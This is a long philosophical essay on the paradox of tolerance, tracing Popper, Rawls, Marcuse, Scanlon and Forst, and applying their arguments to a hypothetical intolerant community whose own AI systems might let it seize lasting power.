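# The paradox of tolerance and intolerant communities with advanced AI

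## What toleration is and why the intolerant pose a problem for it

Toleration is the practice of putting up with beliefs or ways of life that one objects to and could interfere with. It became a central term of European politics during the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation. Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, which allowed Protestants to live in his Catholic kingdom without harassment; the French crown revoked it in 1685. The idea has since spread from religion to politics, sexual conduct and culture, and liberal democracies now protect much of it in law as freedom of conscience, speech and association.

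Most of the classic defenders of toleration refused to extend it to the intolerant. They worried that unlimited toleration would lead to the end of toleration, which the philosopher Karl Popper called the "paradox of tolerance" in 1945. How serious this problem is depends on what toleration is and why anyone should practise it.

### An objection, a reason to accept, and a limit

The German political philosopher Rainer Forst, in *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), builds on earlier work by Preston King and divides toleration into three components. First, a person who tolerates something objects to it because she thinks it is false or bad. Second, she has a reason to accept it that outweighs her objection without removing it. Third, her toleration ends when her reasons against the thing become so strong that no reason for acceptance can offset them. For example, a secular teacher who believes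 that a strict sect gives its children a poor education may still oppose closing the sect's schools, because she holds that parents have a right to bring up children in their own faith. If she learned that the staff beat the pupils, she would no longer tolerate the schools.

Without an objection, there is only approval or indifference, and neither calls for restraint. Bernard Williams gives a historical example in an essay for David Heyd's collection *Toleration: An Elusive Virtue* (1996). After the European wars of religion, some people came to doubt that anyone could know which church was right, and others decided that God did not much mind how Christians worshipped. Both groups stopped persecuting because less seemed to be at stake. Williams counts this as toleration in practice but as something less in attitude. Hardly anyone can feel such doubt or indifference about a movement that plans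 to abolish everyone else's way of life, so any restraint people show towards it has to be toleration in the full sense, with their objection undiminished.

Some objections are not a proper basis for toleration. Forst argues that a racist who refrains from harming people he despises is not showing a virtue. Asking him to be more tolerant would treat his contempt as a judgement he should restrain, when he ought to give it up.

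Philosophers disagree about whether toleration requires power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* treats the power to suppress as a condition of it, since a person without that power is merely enduring. Forst replies that a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would leave others alone even with the means to suppress them. John Horton, in Heyd's collection, accommodates both views: the act of tolerating requires power, but the disposition depends only on what the person would do with power. Williams observes that a group can likewise be intolerant if it would like to suppress or drive out others but has no means of doing so. This seems right, because otherwise a weak sect would become intolerant by acquiring an army, even if none of its members had changed their minds. An intolerant value system, then, is a set of values whose holders would deny others the freedom to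 live by different values if they could.

### Four things that go by the name of intolerance

The words "if they could" blur several distinctions, because people use "intolerance" for at least four different things. A person may believe that other creeds ought to disappear, preach that belief, or act on it, for instance by burning a temple or sacking employees of the wrong faith. A person or group may also have the capacity to impose the belief, meaning the numbers, money, weapons or offices needed to force others to conform. Any of these can easily occur without some of the others. Plenty of people have held such beliefs quietly all their lives, and plenty of preachers have had no followers. A street gang can burn a temple with no prospect of governing, and an ordinary national army could impose a creed on its country but has no wish to.

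In *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (1996), T. M. Scanlon argues that it is surely not intolerant to stop the intolerant from acting on their beliefs. The people they would persecute have a right to protection, and a demand for toleration cannot be a demand to do whatever one believes one must. He finds it harder to decide how to treat the intolerant when they preach their beliefs. If a group maintains that people like him have no place in the society and must leave or die, he doubts that he could regard this as one more point of view with an equal claim to consideration. He concludes that the group's members have a right to be heard as fellow citizens, even though their view has no such right itself. Scanlon admits that this brings him back to the platitude about free speech attributed to Voltaire, and he thinks the difficulty starts with living by it.

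Unlike the rest, capacity is not a fault. It becomes dangerous when combined with the belief, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check because it concerns what people would do with power they do not yet have. The visible evidence of the belief is what people preach and how they act.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, Forst also warns that the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" has a poor record, because those who apply it have often been one-sided themselves. John Locke, the most influential English defender of toleration, excluded Catholics, whom he suspected of loyalty to a foreign authority, and atheists, whom he thought untrustworthy. The literary theorist Stanley Fish and others conclude that every limit is itself an act of intolerance. Forst replies that they confuse rejecting toleration as a norm with refusing to put up with those who reject it.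 A law against lynching, for example, is not intolerant in the sense that lynching is. But his reply holds only where the people who draw the limit can justify it to everyone it affects, a requirement Forst accepts.

### Two families of reasons

The concept of toleration does not specify why people should tolerate something or where toleration should end. The reasons have to come from elsewhere, and two kinds matter most for the problem of the intolerant.

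Instrumental arguments defend liberty for its results, above all that a variety of views helps a society find and correct its errors. John Stuart Mill gave this argument its classic form in 1859, and philosophers still use it. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, reports a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society gains when people care intensely about different things, so that some work on curing cancer while others help the homeless. It also gains when a few people explore unusual moral visions, because one or two may prove to be real advances even if most are mistaken. The post adds in brackets that Nazis are not welcome. Few readers will object, but the listed benefits don't explain exactly why this exception exists or how far it extends.

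The other family rests on equal standing. For Scanlon, every member of a society has an equal claim to help define what the society is and decide what it will become. Members do this by voting and through what he calls informal politics, which includes the examples people set, the ways of life they display, and the books and habits they pass on. This makes toleration risky for everybody. Religion is of no personal importance to Scanlon, and he says he would be very unhappy if nearly everyone around him became deeply religious, even with his legal rights intact, but he would still let it happen. He thinks the alternative is to treat his fellow citizens as a rival group contending for the same territory, and that this would damage his own family too. Children belong to the society as fully as their parents do and may grow up to want a different one, so a parent who makes other people's standing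 depend on agreement with him must do the same to his children.

Scanlon allows that a church or a party may expel those who reject its creed, because membership would otherwise lose its point. He denies this right to countries, since people are born into them and have to obey their laws. Forst reaches a similar position from the idea of justification. He argues that anyone who wants to force a rule on others owes them reasons they could accept as free and equal persons, and that a disputed religious or ethical doctrine cannot provide such reasons. On either account, what people owe each other does not depend on whether liberty has good results.

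The paradox affects the two families differently. On the instrumental view, an intolerant group adds to the diversity of voices but also threatens it, and both effects must be weighed. Once the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, there is no longer an instrumental reason to tolerate the group, even if no member has done anything wrong. If the group might destroy all future diversity, even a small probability could be enough. The instrumental case therefore allows exceptions easily, perhaps too easily, since anyone who fears a doctrine enough can reason the same way. In *Mill and Milquetoast*, David Lewis (1989) imagines an Inquisitor who does so. He grants Mill every benefit of free discussion but still wants to suppress heresy, because he believes that it leads to damnation, which outweighs everything on Mill's list. Lewis thinks the Inquisitor's theology is wrong but finds no error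 in his reasoning.

The equal-standing view rules out such a calculation. People's standing does not depend on their usefulness, so members of an intolerant group keep theirs even if they do more harm than good. Only the equal standing of other people can limit their liberty, and the group violates that when it acts, or perhaps when it is about to act. This protects unpopular people well, but the response may come too late. If a group could move from lawful conduct to unchallengeable power in a single step, nobody would be able to respond by the time of its first violation. Williams raises a further difficulty for defences of toleration that appeal to individual autonomy, an idea closely related to equal standing. The people whom a liberal most needs to tolerate are the least likely to value autonomy, so the liberal's reason for tolerating them gives them no reason to tolerate anyone in return.

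### A prediction rather than a contradiction

Popper's sentence "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance" is about consequences, and Forst treats it as a practical claim. Some readers treat the paradox as a logical one instead. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) compares it to the diagonal arguments of mathematics, in which a rule applied to itself produces its own negation. Forst does point out a related contradiction, which is that someone who tolerated literally everything would have to tolerate both a practice and its suppression. But this proves only that toleration must have some limit, and leaves open whether the intolerant fall outside it. A country could house an intolerant sect for three hundred years without any inconsistency, and the sect might well become more tolerant in that time, as some Christian sects did.

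Toleration destroys itself only if several things happen. An intolerant group must keep its aim, and it must gain the capacity to carry that aim out because others left it alone. Everything else that might have stopped it, from the police to its own members' second thoughts, must then fail. Any of these steps can happen in one country and not in another. Modellers of intolerance also treat the outcome as uncertain. *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (2014) introduces a small fraction of intolerant individuals into a partly tolerant population and calculates whether they can take it over. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (2024) includes the opposite case, a few tolerant newcomers in a wholly intolerant population. These simplified models do not establish what happens in real populations, but such calculations would be unnecessary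 if the paradox were a point of logic.

Lewis shows how a change in power alone can end toleration. Two sides that each think the other's creed disastrous may still settle into what he calls a treaty of toleration, often an unspoken one. Each would most like to win, but prefers coexistence to a war it might lose. To illustrate with numbers Lewis doesn't use, suppose one side values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and defeat at 0. Fighting is then worth 100 multiplied by the chance of winning, so coexistence is the better choice as long as that chance is below 60%. If the chance rises to 70%, that side has reason to fight even though its beliefs haven't changed. Lewis concludes that this defence of toleration fails when one side has victory within reach.

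In 1996 Williams took some comfort in the thought that international commerce and outside influence had made it harder for a fanatical creed to dominate a state for long, though he noted that enforced ideology had worked in the past.

### Advanced AI and the example community

That comfort is less secure if some group acquires advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work for which rulers and movements have needed people, including research, policing and fighting. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of such systems, considers coups in which a small group uses AI to entrench its power permanently. This is usually called lock-in, where one set of values or institutions holds power and nobody can dislodge it. Lock-in is especially harmful if the winners' values are mistaken, which they may easily be. Forethought's *Convergence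 and Compromise* starts from the view that, without serious and coordinated effort, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. One proposed safeguard is a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps, but a creed that abolished all the others would end that period early.

To keep the arguments distinct, suppose a community makes up 1% of a country's population, or half a million people out of fifty million. Its members obey the law, pay their taxes and harm nobody. They own and run their own AI systems. They intend to abolish every other creed once they are able to, and they say so openly in sermons and in print. They have not acted on this intention, and neither they nor their neighbours know how soon their AI systems might give them the capacity to do so.

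Someone who values toleration for its results would ask how likely the community is to succeed and what the country learns from its presence, while someone who bases toleration on people's equal standing would ask what any one of the half million members has done. In 1950 both could safely have waited and watched, because half a million people could not have policed fifty million without first recruiting a great many of them.

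## Popper's argument and the two triggers in it

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science from a Viennese family of Jewish origin, emigrated to New Zealand in 1937. In March 1938 he heard that Hitler had invaded Austria, and he decided that day to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He considered the book part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The paradox of tolerance takes up one paragraph of an endnote to chapter 7, between paradoxes about freedom and democracy. Popper thought that all three had the same solution.

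### The paradoxes of freedom and democracy

Chapter 7 is about Plato, who took the main question of politics to be who should rule and answered that the wise should. Popper objects that anyone who asks this question assumes that some person or class will hold power more or less unchecked, and that the only task left is to choose who. He calls this assumption the theory of sovereignty and argues that every version of it can defeat itself. The wisest man might decide that the best man should rule instead, and the best man might hand power to the majority. The majority might then choose a tyrant, which is the paradox of democracy. Democrats who think that the majority is always entitled to get its way must then oppose the tyrant, because he will end majority rule, and also accept him, because the majority chose him.

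The paradox of freedom is similar. If nothing restrains anyone, the bully is free to enslave the meek, and most people have very little freedom. Popper traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*, in which citizens who want no master stop heeding the laws and prepare the way for a tyrant. Plato was complaining about a wider collapse of authority, in which fathers fear their sons and immigrants count as the equals of citizens. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* rejects Popper's interpretation of the passage, and Popper concedes that Plato expressed the idea "with a very different tendency".

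Popper's solution is to ask how a society can organise its institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. He calls a government a democracy if the ruled can get rid of it without bloodshed, for example through general elections, and a tyranny if they would need a revolution. A democrat in this sense has resolved to avoid tyranny and uses elections as the best means anyone has found. She does not believe that majorities are always right. If a majority votes to abolish democracy, she learns that no method is foolproof, and she can go on fighting the tyrant without contradicting herself. Decades later, in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper was still complaining that readers had missed how far this theory departs from "the rule of the people".

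He treats toleration in the same way. He ends the note by demanding a government that "tolerates all who are prepared to reciprocate, i.e. who are tolerant". This demand creates no paradox because it covers only people prepared to reciprocate. The standard is also strict, since a group that would suppress everyone else given the chance is not prepared to reciprocate, however peacefully it lives in the meantime. Such a group has no claim to toleration, but a government must still decide whether to do anything about it. Popper takes up that decision in the paragraph on tolerance.

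### The six sentences

Popper predicts in the first two sentences that unlimited tolerance must destroy itself. He calls tolerance unlimited when people extend it even to the intolerant and are not prepared to defend their society against an "onslaught".

In the third sentence, Popper says that suppressing "the utterance of intolerant philosophies" would be "most unwise" as long as people can both answer them with rational argument and keep them in check through public opinion. This is weaker than calling suppression wrong. He advises against it because the society can manage without it, whereas Scanlon thinks that the members of an intolerant group have a right to be heard as fellow citizens. Popper mentions no such right here.

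In the fourth sentence, Popper claims a right to suppress the intolerant, "if necessary even by force". He says a society should keep this right in reserve because the intolerant may refuse to argue. They may denounce all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it, and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols". This is the first and narrower trigger, but Popper doesn't specify how many of these steps a movement must take before force is justified. An enclosed religious order that forbids its novices to read hostile books has taken one of them, yet hardly anyone would think this justifies force. Most of his defenders therefore focus on the last step, when people outside the movement begin to get hurt.

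In the fifth sentence, Popper concludes that a society should claim, in the name of tolerance, "the right not to tolerate the intolerant". Much of the disagreement among his readers is about what he wrote next.

In the sixth sentence, Popper goes further and says that any movement "preaching intolerance" places itself outside the law. He says the state should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, as it treats incitement to murder, to kidnapping or to the revival of the slave trade. Speech alone is enough to set off this wider trigger, and his comparisons support both a narrow and a broad reading of which speech counts. Inciting murder means urging someone to do what the law already forbids, and on that model Popper would punish a preacher who sends a mob to burn a temple. But a person can also seek to revive the slave trade by campaigning to make it legal. If Popper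 had that campaigner in mind, he was proposing to punish people for advocating a political programme.

There is also a gap between the third sentence and the fourth. The third covers intolerant people whom argument and public opinion hold in check, and the fourth covers those who have turned to force. A movement could escape those checks without using force, either by winning converts faster than its critics can answer it or by no longer needing the public's good opinion. The narrow trigger gives no guidance about such a movement, while the wide one would have outlawed it as soon as it began preaching intolerance.

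### The dispute over Popper's view

The best-known popular version of the argument is a cartoon that relies on the wide trigger. James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, point out that it omits Popper's third and fourth sentences. Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, collects examples of how people have used the idea. German writers have cited it in favour of outlawing the Alternative for Germany party, and a Brazilian magazine used it to argue for criminal penalties for Holocaust denial. A columnist in the *Daily Telegraph* applied it to fundamentalist Islam, and someone redrew the cartoon with Islamists in place of the Nazis. People can easily apply the argument to such different targets because the wide trigger requires only that somebody call a doctrine intolerant.

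Mounk, Kierstead and Boyd all think that the censors have misread Popper. So does Jason Kuznicki, who argues in *On the Paradox of Tolerance* that Popper would permit force only against people who are already using "fists and pistols". Kuznicki notes that Popper's whole book is a reasoned reply to intolerant ideas, which is a fair point about Popper's habits. But he stops quoting the note just before the sixth sentence, on incitement, which is a problem for his reading. Mounk does quote that sentence, and takes incitement to involve violence or at least the threat of it. In New Zealand's *Dominion Post* in 2019, the journalist Will Harvie concluded from the same sentence that Popper would have banned incitement as well as violence. Kierstead and Boyd accept that Popper would have criminalised incitement to violence, but reply that he compared it only with very grave crimes and never proposed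 a ban on speech that offends or hurts.

Popper's later remarks favour the narrow trigger, and he returned to the topic more often than Mounk suggests. When an editor at Routledge asked in 1978 to reprint part of the note, Popper would agree only if she printed the whole paragraph, because he had proposed the idea "only incidentally and not as my main statement about tolerance". Kierstead and Boyd think the best candidate for a main statement is his 1981 essay "On Toleration". Popper writes there that intolerant groups should be free to publish their theories as long as they present them as "rational proposals", and that others should refute those who defend violence in theory. The duty to tolerate a minority ends, he says, "when the minority begins to act violently". In a remark from *After the Open Society*, a collection of his writings from several decades, he similarly targets religions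 that "not only preach destruction but act accordingly" (reproduced in Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance*, 2015).

In the 1981 essay, however, Popper calls it a "mistaken and dangerous attitude" to suppose that everything short of a violent act deserves toleration. He adds that people need not tolerate even a threat of intolerance, and must not tolerate it "if the threat is getting serious". He also says they should not submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it does so partly in the open and has won a majority. Kierstead and Boyd take "threat" to mean a credible threat of violence. Popper does not state this qualification himself, but they may well be right, since he says in the same passage that the end of democracy leads to arbitrary action and violence.

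Kierstead and Boyd make a similar argument about a lecture Popper gave in Delhi in 1963. He denied the guarantee of free opinion there to people who "seriously propagate intolerance or violence", and they suggest that "or violence" explains what he meant by intolerance. A year earlier he had given students in San Francisco a lecture with much the same wording, which Geremie Barmé reprinted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025). In that version the phrase is simply "seriously propagate intolerance", so Popper evidently thought the sentence could stand without mentioning violence.

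In the San Francisco lecture, Popper also argues that a society owes the intolerant nothing, because they do not reciprocate. He tells of a community in the Indian jungle that held all life sacred, including the lives of tigers, and disappeared because the tigers did not spare its members in return. He draws the same lesson from the Weimar Republic's toleration of Hitler. Yet he adds that an open society may choose, "in times of peace and strength", to put up with a "lunatic fringe" that preaches intolerance. On this account, the preachers keep their freedom because the society is strong enough to tolerate them, and they could lose it if the society grew weaker, even if their preaching had not changed.

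On balance, Popper's settled view looks closer to the narrow trigger than to the cartoon, as long as the narrow trigger includes a serious threat as well as actual violence. The sixth sentence of the note does not fit this view well, but he never disowned it, and the condition he set in 1978 required the publisher to print it with the rest of the note.

### Marcuse and the withdrawal of toleration from the Right

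Twenty years after Popper's book, Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher whom many student radicals of the 1960s admired, defended a much broader intolerance. In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), he called for "intolerance against movements from the Right and toleration of movements from the Left", covering discussion and propaganda as well as action. He would decide whether to tolerate a group by which political side it is on, whereas Popper would look at how it behaves towards its opponents.

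Marcuse agreed with Mill that free discussion leads towards truth only if people can think for themselves. He believed that people in the rich democracies no longer could, because concentrated economic power and the mass media had settled what counted as reasonable before any debate began. Even if a newspaper fairly prints one article for the FBI and one against it, readers who have heard the bureau praised for years will side with the first. In his view, treating all opinions equally therefore protects the dominant opinion. Marcuse also thought that reason and evidence could identify which policies would reduce misery and which would increase it. He concluded that society should withdraw toleration from groups that promote armament, chauvinism or racial and religious discrimination, and from those that oppose extending public services, social security and medical care.

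The last items show how far Marcuse had moved from Popper, since someone who votes against a public health service has not threatened anybody's freedom to live by different values. Marcuse later described his proposal more modestly. He wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* in April 1970 that he had suggested withdrawing toleration only from "demonstrably aggressive and destructive movements on the Right" and had never claimed to possess absolute truth, according to the blog post *Marcuse Defends Repressive Tolerance* (2010). But his 1968 postscript to the essay had repeated that the restrictions would cover opponents of social legislation.

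Marcuse would have everyone who has learned to think rationally and autonomously decide whom to silence, and he admits that in a thoroughly indoctrinated society this would be "a small number indeed". He also admits that the policy presupposes the free society it is supposed to bring about, since only a public already free of indoctrination could be trusted to make that choice.

Alasdair MacIntyre made the main reply to Marcuse in The New York Review of Books in October 1969. Marcuse had written that the purpose of tolerance is truth, and MacIntyre answers that it is rationality. People can be rational and make progress while holding many false beliefs, as long as they state them so that others can see what would count against them, and listen to objections. Someone who holds true beliefs but has silenced every critic has no way to find out when he goes wrong. MacIntyre's example is Soviet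 Marxism, which he thinks became dogma because the state protected it from refutation. He also observes that the Jacobins and Lenin at least professed to believe in a temporary dictatorship of the majority over minorities, whereas Marcuse proposed the dictatorship of a minority over everyone else.

Marcuse anticipated the second charge. In the postscript he says that a minority of politicians, generals and businessmen governs already, with a record that is "not very promising", and that his aim is a struggle for genuine democracy. That is a reasonable complaint about existing governments, but it doesn't answer MacIntyre's first point, because if Marcuse's rational few were mistaken about armament or medical care, they would already have silenced the people most likely to point out the mistake.

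One argument in Marcuse's essay does not depend on his division between Left and Right. American courts had long allowed restrictions on speech that created a "clear and present danger", but Marcuse thought this test came too late, because the time between fascist propaganda and the massacres that followed had become too short for anyone to intervene. He believed that mankind would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war if democracies had acted when the future leaders began their campaign. Even a liberal who rejects the rest of the essay has to estimate how much time there will be between speech and the acts that follow it. Marcuse's own estimate was of little practical use, because he declared the whole period since fascism to be one of clear and present danger, which would make emergency restrictions permanent.

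### Whether unlimited toleration must destroy itself

Popper's prediction gets much of its force from an ambiguity in the term "unlimited tolerance". In his second sentence, it means not being prepared to defend society against an onslaught. A society that offers no resistance will lose to attackers strong enough to overcome it. This is close to true by definition, and no state has ever practised that kind of tolerance. Every liberal democracy arrests people who burn temples, even if it lets them preach intolerance. The claim that would support censorship is that a society which punishes intolerant acts but permits intolerant speech will also be destroyed.

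Mounk argues that history refutes that second claim. Fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage deeply immoral, but today a large majority supports same-sex marriage and sees nothing wrong with interracial marriage. This change happened with unusually few limits on speech. He reports similar shifts in Western Europe, South America and much of East Asia. These shifts are good evidence against the "must" in the claim. They are weaker evidence that permitting intolerant speech is always safe, partly because countries where democracy collapsed had less chance to record such improvement, and partly because the change took decades, while the police and courts kept working.

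Two results from formal models also suggest that a few intolerant newcomers are not enough to guarantee the end of tolerance, though neither predicts what a real country will do. *How fear of future outcomes affects social dynamics* (2016) compares Popper's claim with a well-known result in evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread through a population. People who cooperate with everyone are vulnerable to a few who never cooperate, but they can survive if reputations matter and people can talk to one another, because others learn who the cheats are and stop helping them. The paper also describes a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod in which periods of high and low tolerance alternate.

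Reputation works as a defence only against people who need something from their neighbours. Popper describes a similar dependence in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, though not in the note. Earlier in chapter 7, he argues that no ruler's power has ever been unchecked, because even the strongest tyrant needs "his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen" and has to make concessions to keep them. He says this holds as long as no one man can gather enough physical power to dominate all the others, and as long as the world of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* has not arrived. He says that he mentions these facts only to head off objections and that his argument does not rest on them, but they matter a great deal to his prediction about tolerance. A movement that needs helpers has to recruit them from the society it wants to abolish, which gives its neighbours many chances to refuse. Without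 that need, it would come much closer to making the "must" in his prediction true.

### The triggers and the example community

Suppose that preachers in the community of half a million debate anyone who turns up, print their critics' replies and let their own members read whatever they like, and that nobody has used violence. The community is meeting its opponents on the level of argument, so it has not set off the narrow trigger. On Kuznicki's reading of Popper, the country may not act against it until violence starts.

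Popper's third sentence is less reassuring, because it calls suppression unwise as long as argument can answer the intolerant and public opinion keeps them in check. Argument has worked in one sense, since 99% of the country remains unconvinced. But public opinion checks a movement mainly by denying it recruits, votes and money, and the community hopes its AI systems will make recruits unnecessary. The community may therefore fall between the third sentence and the fourth, with one of the two checks already failing but no violence so far.

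The wide trigger applies immediately, because the community preaches intolerance every week and publishes the sermons. Under Popper's sixth sentence, that places it outside the law. The same would have been true a century ago, when the community could have harmed nobody, and it would be true of a village congregation of thirty with the same creed and no computers. Because this trigger ignores capacity, it cannot distinguish a dangerous group from a harmless one. It also gives the community a reason to keep the creed but stop publishing the sermons, which are the neighbours' best evidence of what it intends. Marcuse's test would help no more, since it would spare the community if its creed belonged to the Left.

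The 1981 essay comes closest to a usable rule, but in this case it could support either tolerating the preachers or refusing to. Popper would let them freely publish a theory of why all other creeds ought to disappear. But when they add that they will bring this about as soon as they are able, they are making a threat, and he would forbid toleration once the threat became serious. Often they do both in the same sermon. How serious the threat is depends on what their AI systems can do. The sermons have not changed in years, so an official applying Popper's test would learn little from them and would need to inspect the AI systems.

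## Rawls's argument for tolerating intolerant sects until liberty is in danger

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that an intolerant sect should keep its full liberty until other citizens have good grounds to believe that free institutions are in danger. He expects such danger to be rare, because people who live under fair institutions tend to become attached to them, and a sect that others leave in peace will probably grow milder. But he admits that some sects may be too strong, or grow too fast, for tolerance to moderate them.

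Rawls's argument relies on a thought experiment he calls the original position. People choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their religion or how many others share it. Rawls thinks they would insist on equal liberty of conscience, because allowing the dominant religion to suppress the others would put at risk convictions they might turn out to hold sacred. He also gives the basic liberties priority over other goods, so a government may limit them only to protect liberty itself, never to make the country richer. He calls a society well-ordered if its citizens accept such principles and its institutions satisfy them, and he imagines the intolerant sect appearing in a society like this.

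### Why the intolerant cannot complain

Rawls first argues that an intolerant sect would have no right to complain if others suppressed it. To complain, in his sense, is to protest in good faith that somebody has broken a principle that both sides accept. A man who would silence heretics if he had the power accepts no principle that forbids others to silence him, so he has no grounds for complaint.

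The intolerant man can answer that he makes no exception for himself, since he also lives by his principle that everyone should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls replies that people who agree on this principle still have to settle who decides what God requires. Nobody in the original position would give that decision to a single authority, since it might be the head of a different church. The intolerant man's principle therefore gives him no claim to more liberty than his neighbours. This argument is unlikely to persuade a believer who is certain of his interpretation and sees no reason to think from behind a veil of ignorance. At most, it shows everyone else why applying his principle consistently does not make his demand fair.

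Rawls argues that though an intolerant sect cannot complain of being suppressed, citizens outside it can object, because a government acts unjustly whenever it denies someone equal liberty without sufficient reason. Similarly, a bystander can object to a lie told to a habitual liar, even though the liar is in no position to complain. The citizens outside the sect also have what Rawls calls a natural duty to uphold a just constitution, even when other people are disposed to act unjustly. Rawls therefore does not share Popper's conclusion, drawn from a similar premise, that a society owes the intolerant nothing.

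Self-protection can justify restricting an intolerant sect. Everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, and Rawls says that justice does not require people to "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence". A sect that poses no immediate danger to anyone's liberty is a harder case. Rawls says that citizens should leave it free as long as the constitution is secure, and may restrict it only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger. This condition rules out restrictions based on a threat that a government invented to get rid of a nuisance, as well as those based on sincere but unfounded panic.

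Even then, they may not restrict the sect on the ground that its neighbours would gain more freedom than its members would lose. Rawls rejects weighing some people's gains against others' losses in this way for liberty, as he does for wealth and welfare. The restriction has to protect a constitution that gives everyone equal liberty, including the sect's members. Like Scanlon and Forst, Rawls bases toleration on people's equal standing. But to apply his exception, citizens have to predict what the sect will do and whether their institutions will survive it.

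### What counts as evidence of danger

In section 34, on limits to liberty of conscience in general, Rawls explains how reliable such a forecast must be. He says a government may limit this liberty only if it can reasonably expect public order to suffer otherwise. The evidence must come from ordinary observation and ways of reasoning that everybody recognises, including uncontroversial scientific methods. The damage must be "reasonably certain or imminent", so a possibility is not enough, and in some cases neither is a probability.

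Rawls tests some historical arguments for persecution against this standard. Thomas Aquinas argued that if rulers may execute forgers for corrupting the coinage, which only supports earthly life, they may surely execute heretics for corrupting the faith, which is the life of the soul. Rawls answers that nobody can establish the premise about the soul by commonly accepted reasoning. Rousseau thought that people could not live at peace with neighbours they believed to be damned, so he would not have tolerated any religion that taught that there was no salvation outside the church. Rawls replies that experience has not confirmed this, and that a psychological argument made in advance of experience, however plausible, is not enough to justify giving up toleration.

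Rawls still prefers Rousseau's mistake to Aquinas's, because later evidence could correct Rousseau's claim about public order, and Locke's similar claim for excluding Catholics and atheists, but not Aquinas's claim about the soul. The comparison also shows how easily clever people can misjudge which doctrines make bad citizens. Anyone who says today that a creed will lead its believers to seize power is making the same kind of claim as Rousseau, and has to show that it is more than a guess about their psychology.

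In section 35, Rawls refers to "considerable risks" to citizens' legitimate interests, which sounds less demanding than the near certainty in the other section. When a threat grows slowly, the two standards have much the same effect, because citizens can wait until harm is nearly certain and still act in time. The standards differ for a threat that is improbable, very large and sudden, but Rawls does not discuss that case.

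Fumagalli, in *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?*, reads the two sections together and concludes that a state that intervenes too early behaves like one with an official creed, while a state that waits too long may no longer be able to contain the threat. On this reading the threat must be visible in the present, so a past danger or a predicted one does not count. Fumagalli also requires belief in the threat to be widespread, which seems to go beyond Rawls. Rawls asks for evidence that everyone could accept, and a large majority can be frightened without having any. For example, most of Locke's Protestant readers probably thought Catholics were dangerous.

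### The stabilising forces, and the sect that outruns them

Rawls can set such a high standard of evidence because he expects intolerance to weaken over time in a just society. He says that citizens should not think one another incapable of a sense of justice unless equal liberty itself makes this necessary, and that they should remember the "inherent stability" of just institutions. A just constitution protects members of the sect as it does everyone else. According to a psychological principle that he develops later in the book, people gradually become loyal to a just constitution if it protects their liberties and they benefit from it, other things being equal.

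The later chapters describe this as a process that starts in childhood. Children come to love and trust parents who plainly love them. As they grow up, they join schools, teams and workplaces, form ties with people who visibly do their share, and begin to want to do their own. Eventually they see that they and the people they care about benefit from fair institutions, and they come to want to uphold the principles behind those institutions. At each stage people respond in kind to others who treat them well. A sect that runs its own schools and employs its own members may give them little experience of cooperating with outsiders, so the process would probably take longer there, perhaps a generation or more.

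Rawls says the sect will tend to lose its intolerance unless it is powerful enough at the outset to "impose its will straightway" or gains ground so quickly that the psychological principle "has no time to take hold". If the stabilising forces cannot convert a sect this strong or fast-growing, the situation "presents a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve". Whether citizens should then limit the sect's liberty "depends on the circumstances", because a theory of justice describes the constitution they are trying to preserve but cannot determine which measures will preserve it.

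This is the most important passage in section 35 for the problem of advanced AI. Rawls says that citizens can no longer count on converting a sect that grows too quickly for the stabilising forces to work. They therefore lose their main reason for thinking that they can safely wait. But rapid growth alone does not entitle them to suppress the sect, because they still need a sincere and reasonable belief that their institutions are in danger before they may restrict it. A sect of thirty people might double its membership every year for a while and still be thirty years away from threatening anyone. Another might stay fiercely intolerant for centuries without ever having the means to act on its creed.

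Rawls also does not specify what kind of growth matters. He was writing mainly about religious sects, which normally become stronger by gaining members. Recruiting takes time, and new members bring the habits of the society they grew up in. But his first condition concerns the power to impose the sect's will, and a sect can gain that power without converting anyone, for instance by acquiring weapons. The exception makes most sense if it covers both kinds of growth, since in either case the sect could become dominant before its members had learned to value the constitution. Whether a sect is growing too fast then depends partly on how these two rates compare, which Rawls does not try to calculate.

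### Containment, constitutional crisis and outlaw states

Rawls later gave up the assumption that the citizens of a free society would share one philosophical outlook. His *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005) starts from the observation that free people will always disagree about religion and morality. He hoped that they could still agree on political principles, each for their own reasons. He calls people reasonable if they will propose fair terms of cooperation, keep to them when others do, and accept that honest, intelligent people may disagree with them about the deepest questions. An intolerant sect is not reasonable in this sense, and Rawls concedes that there will always be doctrines that reject at least one democratic freedom.

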